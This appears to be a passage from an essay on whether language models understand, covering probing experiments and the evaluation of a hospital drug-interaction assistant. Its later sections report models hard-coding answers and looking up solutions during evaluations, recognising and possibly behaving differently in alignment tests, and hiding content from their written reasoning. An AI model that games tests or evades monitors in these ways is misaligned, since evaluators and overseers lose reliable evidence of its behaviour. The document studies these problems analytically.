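That doesn't show that the model uses a board, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Someone with enough background knowledge could find jet streams in a climate simulation that has no variable for them, but nobody would say that the simulation understands jet streams. A powerful probe may also compute some of the information itself. Li's successful probes were small neural networks, while simpler linear probes did badly.

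Linear probes succeeded once Nanda and colleagues trained them to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. These probes recovered the whole board almost perfectly. Since a linear probe can do very little computation, the model must have already computed most of the position.

To test whether the model uses the board, Li's team changed its internal state so that the probe read a different disc on one square, but left the list of moves alone. The model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. This happened even for positions that can't occur in any real game, as Freeborn points out, so memorised sequences can't explain it. However, the model doesn't rely on its board equally throughout a game, and seems to switch to simpler shortcuts towards the end.

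### Program states, and what the probe learned

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, developed a control for what a probe computes itself rather than reads from the model. They generated 500,000 random programs for a robot on an 8×8 grid, each with six to ten instructions such as "move" and "turn left". The training text for each program gave five starting grids, the resulting grids, and then the program, but never the grids in between. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

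Jin and Rinard trained probes on the model's internal states as it wrote each instruction. The probes predicted where the robot would be after that instruction, which way it would face, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The best probe had a combined accuracy of 82.3% on these three predictions, and a linear probe had 63.2%. In the second half of training, these scores and the model's success at writing programs rose closely together.

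Jin and Rinard tested whether the model merely stores the instructions while the probe learns to carry them out. They gave the instructions different meanings, as if "turn right" made the robot step forward, and trained new probes to read off the states that would result. If the model only stored the instructions, the new probes should do about as well as the old ones, because the instructions are the same. The new probes did worse, which suggests that the model's internal states fit the real meanings better than the invented ones, and that the original probes' accuracy can't come entirely from what the probes themselves learned.

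The control changes what the probe has to learn but not the model itself, so it doesn't establish that the model uses these states when it picks the next instruction. Establishing that would require changing the states, as Li's team did with the Othello board.

Jin and Rinard also found signs that the model represents states that the program hasn't reached yet, but this evidence is weak. For two instructions ahead, the best probe scored 77.3%, while assuming that nothing would change scored 75.6%. For one instruction ahead, the probe did worse than that assumption.

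The result is relevant to Bender and Koller's thought experiment about a model trained only on Java code, but it doesn't refute them, because the starting and final grids work much like the unit tests they accepted as a source of partial grounding.

### Impossible streets and a good map

For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of turns. The most accurate model, trained on random walks, predicted a legal turn 99% of the time. But the map implied by its routes was full of streets that don't exist, and forced detours badly disrupted its navigation. The researchers concluded that the models had no coherent map of the city.

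Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the model trained on random walks. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the intersection from the model's internal states with at least 90% accuracy. When the taxi was one turn from its destination, they then replaced the model's internal pattern for the taxi's intersection with the pattern for another intersection, from which a different turn led to the same destination. In 200 such cases, the model chose the right turn for the substituted intersection 93% of the time. It never chose that turn without the replacement, and it did so only 8% of the time when they used the patterns of random intersections.

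They also tested the streets by putting in the pattern for one intersection, giving the model a turn, and checking which other pattern grew most. For 76.6% of streets, it was the pattern for the correct next intersection.

The same work illustrates why probes need controls. A linear probe accounted for 98.8% of the variation in the latitude and longitude of intersections, but the same method accounted for about half of it on an untrained network. Beckmann and colleagues also don't show that the model uses this geographical layout.

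The impossible streets arise because the model's patterns for different intersections overlap, since it fits 4,516 intersections into a few hundred dimensions. When the signal for the current position weakens, the pattern for a different intersection can become stronger, and the model may then choose a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual location. Many of these mix-ups are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. The problem is worst on long trips. Training routes started 9 moves from the destination, but half of the test routes started 32 or more moves away.

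When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every move, the share of test routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. On routes with forced detours, the share that reached the destination rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The correction removed about two thirds of the illegal routes but less than a quarter of the failures on detours.

Their finding also depends on the training data and the training objective. In a smaller model trained on shortest routes, they could identify only 12.7% of intersections that accurately and recovered only 23.5% of the streets, so the original verdict still looks right for that model. At the same size, a model trained with the method of *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, which also trains the model to predict its own next internal state, encoded 94.8% of the streets, compared with 81.9% for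 ordinary training.

The taxi model also casts doubt on the test based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The model failed the test on 94 of them, although its internal states correctly identified the shared intersection every time. An Othello model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on the same test, but this may likewise be poor evidence that it doesn't track the board.

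Dr Decode would probably credit the taxi model with understanding Manhattan's streets, and Dr Benchmark would point to the illegal turns. Freeborn's definition handles the case better than either, because it requires both an internal model and the ability to use it, and allows for degrees. The taxi model has the map but can use it reliably only on fairly short trips.

### Fractured understanding

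Large language models seem to combine good internal models with shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 by several routes in parallel. One estimates the answer at around 92, others work out its last digits, and together they give 95. When a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one route favours sports in general and another links Jordan to basketball.

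These routes can interfere with each other. In 2025, researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of syllogisms correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to how plausible the sentences are can override it. The model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd. Michael Lepori and colleagues found in 2026 that models can build a representation from the text in front of them and still fail to use it when a task requires it.

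In another study from 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues tried to separate memorisation from more general mechanisms by removing the parts of a model that matter only for a few inputs. This suppressed the model's ability to recite text word for word and answer factual questions from memory, but largely spared its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a supplied text. So memorisation and more general abilities rely on partly different parts of the same model.

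Freeborn calls the typical result fractured understanding, meaning that the system has learned real regularities, but not in the unified form that scientists aim for. Understanding can be fractured in five ways. A model's internal variables may not be the natural ones, as when the Othello model tracked "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The model may have many local rules where one principle would do. A small, irrelevant change in the input may make it switch rules. It may rely on regularities that hold only in the training data, such as cows appearing on grass. And it may mix separate factors so thoroughly that it can't reuse them individually.

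Freeborn attributes the patchwork to training, which rewards correct predictions and so does little to replace a patchwork that already predicts correctly. The clock model learned a single rule only because its training also penalised large parameters and because a simple rule existed. A patchwork would explain why the same system can do something very difficult and then fail at something easy.

Fractured understanding can still count as understanding. Most people who can catch a ball couldn't write down the equations for its flight, and they would probably miss it on the moon. But when a model relies on a patchwork of mechanisms, solving a hard problem is weaker evidence that it can solve an easier one of the same kind, because a different mechanism may handle the easier problem.

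### Dominoes, proofs and electrons

*Beyond World Models* argues that even a perfect internal model can fall short of human understanding. It treats a world model as a representation of objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. Its best example is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes that pop back up after they fall. To enter a number, you set up that many dominoes in a row, and a chain reaction tests whether the number is prime. If it has a divisor, a particular stretch of dominoes falls.

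Suppose you input 641 and ask why a certain domino in that stretch never falls. You can use a model of the dominoes to answer that none of its neighbours fell, and then that none of their neighbours fell either. But the whole pattern occurs because 641 is prime, and you would never find that explanation by tracking dominoes.

The natural reply is that an internal model could represent what the network computes as well as the dominoes. This would make the model more compact, since whether the number is prime predicts which stretch will fall, without the need to track thousands of dominoes. *Beyond World Models* anticipates this reply and objects that it makes the theory irrefutable, because if a state can stand for anything, defenders can always say that the states include the missing understanding.

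Defenders can answer that objection because whether a particular model has a particular state is an empirical question, so they can't invent states whenever they need them. If a model represents 641 as prime, researchers should be able to find that state and reverse it. The model should then predict that the divisor stretch will fall, even though the input still has 641 dominoes. A model that only tracks dominoes would have no such state. The taxi experiments show that this kind of search can fail, since the model trained on shortest routes had a poor map.

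Niels Bohr proposed in 1913 that electrons can occupy only certain orbits, to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies. Following Karl Popper, *Beyond World Models* holds that someone who can picture the orbits but doesn't know what problem they solved doesn't understand Bohr's theory. That may be right, but understanding the theory is different from understanding atoms. It partly involves understanding what physicists could and couldn't explain in 1913, so it requires a model of that situation as well as a model of the atom. Freeborn's definition allows for this because it always specifies what the system understands.

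Mathematical proofs are the hardest case for a model-based account. Henri Poincaré observed that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in this order and not another, as well as whether each step is correct. A record of the steps and the rules connecting them doesn't explain the order. A better model would represent the purpose of each step, so that it could predict which later steps would fail if that step were removed and what could replace it. The definition allows such a model, but the Othello, robot and taxi experiments tested only for positions and the rules for changing them.

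## Applying the definitions to a deployed assistant

Suppose a company offers a hospital an assistant for its pharmacists and claims that the assistant understands drug interactions. A typical interaction is between warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and fluconazole, which treats fungal infections. Fluconazole blocks an enzyme that breaks down warfarin, so a patient who takes both can build up too much warfarin and bleed. The antibiotic rifampicin makes the body produce more of the enzyme, so warfarin works less well and the patient may get a clot.

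Chen and colleagues propose five steps for judging a claim like the company's: specify the system, specify what it is supposed to understand, choose an account of understanding, check that the evidence fits that account, and only then give a verdict. They expect people to go back and narrow the claim along the way.

### Choosing the system

Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels. A base system is a general technique, such as the design that most language models share. A trained system is one model with fixed parameters. An embedded system is a trained system plus resources it can use while running, such as a database. A distributed system is a larger unit that can include several models or a person, and understanding need not belong to any one part of it.

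| Level | In the hospital | Does it understand drug interactions? |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Language models in general | No general answer, since a model trained only on Victorian novels would know nothing about warfarin |
| Trained | This model without any tools | Common interactions fairly well, rare or new ones badly |
| Embedded | The model with a current drug database | Probably better, if it consults the database when it should |
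| Distributed | A pharmacist using the assistant | Depends on how they work together |

The review *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* reports that trained models did well on common interactions but failed on rare ones and on guidelines newer than their training data. A database could help with both. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites a test on which GPT-4's factual accuracy improved by 33% to 49% when it could use retrieved documents, with no change to the model.

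Results for people working with a model vary more. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested pharmacists on 40 written cases containing 90 medication errors and other drug-related problems. With a model's help, they identified the problems 32% more accurately than without it, and better than the model did alone. Even with this help, they missed a third of the problems that could have caused serious harm.

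Doctors in a 2024 trial that Lin describes benefited much less from GPT-4. The model alone scored 16 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors using conventional resources, but doctors with access to it scored only 2 points higher, a difference that could have been due to chance. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the model assessed each case separately, and the AI then combined their assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources. An assistant's good score on its own therefore doesn't show that it will help a pharmacist, nor does a pharmacist's success with it show that it understands much.

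### Choosing the target and the account

"Drug interactions" is still too vague. Someone can know that warfarin and fluconazole are dangerous together without knowing why, or understand the enzyme involved without knowing whether a particular patient should stop the fluconazole or take less warfarin. An assistant could do well on lists of dangerous pairs and badly on decisions about patients, so the hospital has to decide which of these abilities it is asking about.

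On an ability-based account, an assistant understands drug interactions if it reliably answers questions about what would happen with unfamiliar pairs of drugs, regardless of how it produces the answers. The hospital could ask it what would happen if the patient took rifampicin instead, and what would happen once they stopped. The enzyme would then return to its normal level, so a warfarin dose that a doctor had raised to compensate for rifampicin would be too high.

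A model-based account requires the assistant to have an internal representation of the enzyme's activity that affects its predictions about every drug the enzyme breaks down. Researchers could look for this representation by changing the assistant's internal state and checking whether all those predictions change together. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) points out that a system can pass on an ability-based account and fail on a model-based one.

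If the hospital also requires the right causal history, the assistant probably meets that requirement, because pharmacologists wrote about real patients and the model learned from their texts. The link is weaker if developers trained the model on cases that another model invented. History matters more when the target is a person. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. The therapist has never met a second Alex, who is similar in the relevant ways, but conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. If the therapist understands only the Alex it has met, the difference must lie in its history.

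The other possible requirement is subjective experience. This is plausible for understanding grief, but there is little reason to require it for understanding a drug interaction. Most pharmacists have never taken warfarin with fluconazole, but people still credit them with understanding how the two drugs interact.

### Matching the evidence and stating the claim

*Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5's answers about intensive-care patients with those of UpToDate's interaction checker, a conventional reference tool. This is a sensible way to find out whether ChatGPT-5 can replace or supplement the checker, but it can't distinguish a system that understands why drugs interact from one that looks up the interactions. The checker itself would get a perfect score, since its answers are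 the standard. The test would also count a real interaction that the checker had missed as a false alarm.

In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, Huang, Sun and Liu (2026) gave five models 100 prescriptions from the question bank of a Chinese competition for pharmacists. A pharmacist who does well in the competition has usually also spent years dealing with patients, so a high score suggests abilities that the questions don't test. A model can score well without that experience, so its score may not indicate the same general ability. Chen and colleagues make the same point about GPT-4 and the American bar exam.

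The company could more carefully claim that, without tools, this version of the model can identify most of the common interactions that UpToDate lists. A hospital could accept that and still say, on a model-based account, that nobody has shown that the model understands how the drugs interact. Neither statement supports the company's original claim.

### Where the assistant begins and ends

The procedure assumes that someone can specify the system, which is hard to do for a commercial assistant. A router may send easy questions to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive one. If $w_i(x)$ is the probability that question $x$ goes to model $i$, the probability that a user gets answer $y$ is

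$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, P_i(y \mid x, r, h)$$

where $r$ is whatever the assistant retrieves from databases and $h$ is what it has stored about the user. The definitions of meaning, knowledge and understanding mostly concern a single $P_i$, but users see only the combined result.

This can make a definition give misleading results. Suppose an assistant routes questions about a certain pair of drugs according to server load, so that 70% go to a model that always answers "avoid" and 30% go to one that always answers "safe". The semantic entropy of the assistant's answers is 0.61 nats, which suggests uncertainty, although neither model ever changes its answer. The problem is worse for a model-based account, because no single set of internal states produces the answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that outsiders who can't see how a system works may have to assess it at whatever level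 they can observe. According to *AI in 2025*, routing to cheap models and other cost-cutting probably hide what the best models can do, so an assessment of the whole product may underrate its best model.

Memory also makes the boundary unclear. Lin distinguishes what a model's parameters encode, what is in the current conversation, and what the product stores elsewhere. Suppose a patient mentions warfarin in March and asks about fluconazole in June. The assistant may warn them about the interaction only because the product saved a note in March and added it to the prompt in June. If the patient deletes the note, the warning may disappear, even though the pharmacology encoded in the model's parameters hasn't changed.

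Filters can cause the same kind of difference. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model, with stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable. For the previous version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Fable's safeguards would block some harmless requests. If they blocked a pharmacist's question about a toxic drug, Fable would fail to answer it, while Mythos might answer correctly. The two products would then differ in understanding on an ability-based account, but not on a model-based account applied to the underlying model.

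### New versions under an old claim

Anthropic published the system card for version 5.1 of these models on 1 September 2026 and released version 5.2 ten weeks later, on 9 November. Medical research is slower than this release schedule. Ceylan and colleagues published their test of ChatGPT-5 in September 2026, and by December British government researchers were reporting results for GPT-6 Astra.

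Even an evaluation of the right version may be based on an early snapshot of it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, published its assessment of Mythos 5.2 on the day of the release, but its observations dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot. Anyone who applies the assessment to the released model must also assume that nothing important changed in between.

If the hospital tests its assistant in September and the company replaces the model in November, the claim that "the assistant understands drug interactions" stays on the company's website, but nobody has tested the system it now describes. The new model is probably better overall, but it may be worse at something the hospital relies on. The assistant can also improve without any change to the model, for example if the company adds a newly discovered interaction to the database.

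Definitions based on causal history are least affected by updates, because "warfarin" refers to the same drug before and after an update as long as both versions' training texts come from the same community. A claim about the assistant's ability or internal structure needs a version number and a date.

### Sets that nobody can list

Many of the definitions also quantify over sets too large to check in full. A hospital that uses 2,000 drugs has about two million possible pairs and 1.3 billion possible groups of three, even before counting doses, diseases and ways of wording the question. Comparing the meanings of "Avoid fluconazole with warfarin" and "Don't combine these two" would require the probabilities of every possible continuation. Establishing that the assistant believes the warning as part of a deductively closed system would require all its consequences. Finding a keystone set would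 require every way a model could misunderstand drug interactions, including ways no pharmacist has thought of.

Researchers use samples instead, which estimate averages well but are poor at finding rare failures. If a dangerous combination comes up in one of every 100,000 questions, a random sample of 300 questions has only a 0.3% chance of including it. The assistant could answer all 300 correctly and still get that combination wrong every time. The review found that models were weakest on rare interactions.

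Examiners can sensibly include more of the rare combinations, but the result then depends on their list, which will omit any interaction that nobody has thought of. This is less of a problem for a model-based account, because evidence that the assistant represents the enzyme correctly would give some reason to trust its answers about untested combinations. But that evidence also comes from a sample of cases, and a model that uses its representation of the enzyme for one question may rely on a shortcut for the next.

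### Training for the test

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. If the company fine-tunes its assistant on the question bank from the pharmacists' competition, the score will rise whether or not the assistant gets better with patients.

Training on the test makes a pass much weaker evidence that a model has the concept. In the earlier example, 40% of the models that lacked the concept still passed, and a model that passed had a 71% chance of having it. If training on the test raises the 40% to 95%, that chance falls to 51%, and the hospital learns almost nothing from a pass.

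This can happen without any training on the questions. The UK's AI Security Institute notes that, during evaluations, models have searched online for existing solutions and written fixed answers into programming tasks. Both can make a model appear more capable than it is. An assistant with web access could find the competition's official answers.

Other measures are open to the same objection. Rewarding a model for consistent answers will lower its semantic entropy, even if it becomes consistently wrong. If developers reward it for satisfying a particular probe, it may learn to do so without representing the subject any better. Reference through causal history is harder to game, because optimisation cannot change where a word came from.

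The usual remedy is to write new questions and keep them secret. But two versions of an assistant are easiest to compare on the same questions, and the longer a hospital reuses questions, the more likely they are to leak or to influence how the company adjusts its product.

### Tests that the model recognises

A secret test can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. (An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.)

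If the same percentage applied to a test of 300 questions about drugs, the model would answer only 12 without suspecting a test. Getting all 300 right would normally be good evidence of an error rate below about 1%. But if suspicion might have changed its answers, only those 12 are evidence of how it answers when it doesn't suspect a test, and 12 correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to about 22%. The real figure for drug questions is probably much less worrying. An ordinary question about warfarin looks the same in a test as in a hospital, so the model is less likely to treat it differently.

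A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls the ideal "evaluation invariance", meaning that a model acts the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 scored 43% of transcripts as showing that the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. cheema complains that Anthropic said little or nothing about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The direction matters to the hospital because the assistant's score is too high if it is more careful during tests and too low if it holds back.

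Test recognition mainly affects ability-based accounts, including keystone tests, because they use behaviour in tests to predict behaviour elsewhere. It also affects attempts to infer a model's beliefs from its answers. Model-based accounts are less affected because researchers can look for test recognition in the model's internal states, as Anthropic did. Accounts based on causal history aren't affected.

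Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI study, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

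Unwritten reasoning matters most for definitions that depend on how a model reached its answer. On the traditional account of knowledge, the assistant's belief that a combination is dangerous must be justified, and the easiest way to check this was to read its reasoning. This was also the easiest way to check whether the assistant was right by luck, for example because it confused fluconazole with another drug that also interacts with warfarin. A reader can't find such a mistake if the written reasoning leaves out the step that contains it.

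Unwritten reasoning is no problem for an ability-based account that scores only the answers, and such an account might count it as a further ability. It leaves the definition in a model-based account unchanged but makes the evidence harder to get. An immediate answer used to suggest that a model had remembered it. If models can do 40 minutes of a student's work without writing anything down, an immediate answer about warfarin may also come from reasoning, which gives some support to the view that models understand.

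### One concept, several, or one that travels

Some of these difficulties are practical and would arise with any definition. There is a separate dispute over why no agreed definition exists, with at least three possible answers.

One possibility is that "understanding" is a single concept that nobody has defined correctly yet. People agree about many cases, such as Block's lookup table, so perhaps they share a concept that the right analysis will eventually capture. Definitions in other fields have taken centuries. A better analysis might show that Dr Benchmark or Dr Decode was confused, but despite all the proposals so far, there is little sign of an analysis that both would accept.

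Another answer is that the word "understanding" covers several concepts. Chen and colleagues' scheme is compatible with this view, which they call pluralism. They imagine four scientists who disagree about whether an AI system understands anxiety because one looks at its internal states, one at its performance, one at its history and one at whether it has experiences. If each said which kind of understanding they meant, much of the dispute would disappear, leaving the question of which kind matters for a given purpose. Chen and colleagues suggest performance for tools, internal models for systems that scientists study to learn something, and perhaps history and experience for companions and therapists.

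Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, defends a third answer, that understanding is one concept whose criteria change as people carry it from one practice to another. We expect different things of a school pupil, a civil engineer and a mathematics professor when we say that they understand calculus, and none of these uses is the real one. The grammar of "understand" also allows for different standards, since someone can understand a subject "well for a four-year-old", just as they can be tall for their age. On the pluralist view, one could in principle list and label the senses of the word, but on Stokhof's view the list would never be final, because new practices keep changing the criteria.

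The hospital's case fits this view well. A patient understands a drug interaction if they know what not to take, a pharmacist if they can adjust the treatment, and a pharmacologist if they can explain the enzyme's role. It would be strange to say that only the pharmacologist really understands it, or that "understand" is ambiguous in the way that "bank" is.

Stokhof argues that, even on this view, a community can't simply decide what counts as understanding, because practices have a purpose and nature limits what works. Hospitals check prescriptions to protect patients, so a hospital can't make a dangerous assistant competent by agreeing to call it competent.

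Stokhof is less convincing on what current chatbots lack. Stokhof gives the example of a watch that reminds its owner to stand up even when they are ill, and says that it doesn't understand because it can't take the wider situation into account. A drug checker that repeats its warning after a doctor has reduced the warfarin dose has the same fault, but an assistant that reads the patient's notes might not. Stokhof also argues that human understanding always involves action and a body, so calling what chatbots do "understanding language" splits the concept in two. That boundary is surprisingly firm for a concept that is supposed to extend to new cases. A pharmacist who gives advice only by telephone still understands drug interactions, and Stokhof would have to say that having a body is what separates the pharmacist from a chatbot.

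### The case for a thin definition

A hospital can't wait for this dispute to end. Lin's advice is to treat the deployed configuration as the thing to evaluate, and to ask which tasks it can reliably perform. A thin definition of understanding does just that: for the purposes of this hospital, the assistant understands drug interactions if it performs specified tasks to a specified standard. The resulting claim might be:

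"In October 2026, version 3 of the assistant, connected to the hospital's drug database, flagged 290 of the 300 serious interactions in a sample of our prescriptions and gave a correct reason for 270 of them."

This claim has several advantages over the company's. It identifies the system and the date, so readers can see that it no longer applies when the version changes. Another hospital can repeat the test, and pharmacists can examine the ten missed interactions. People can agree on the claim even if they disagree about whether machines understand anything.

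It also fits how courts have handled responsibility. Lin cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information. The tribunal held the airline liable and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot might be responsible for its own statements. It did not need to decide whether the chatbot understood what it had written.

The main drawback of a thin claim is that it covers only what somebody has tested. When people say that a pharmacist understands interactions, they partly mean that he or she will cope with a drug that came on the market last week. The claim about 300 interactions implies nothing about that drug. Evidence of a good internal model might support a conclusion about it, so researchers have reason to keep a richer definition even if hospitals don't use one. A thin definition also suits an AI therapist poorly, because patients may care about more than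 whether it performs its tasks.

The hospital can look up the new drug's known interactions, write questions that require more than repeating them, and test the assistant again. If it fails, pharmacists can check prescriptions for the drug themselves until the assistant improves.
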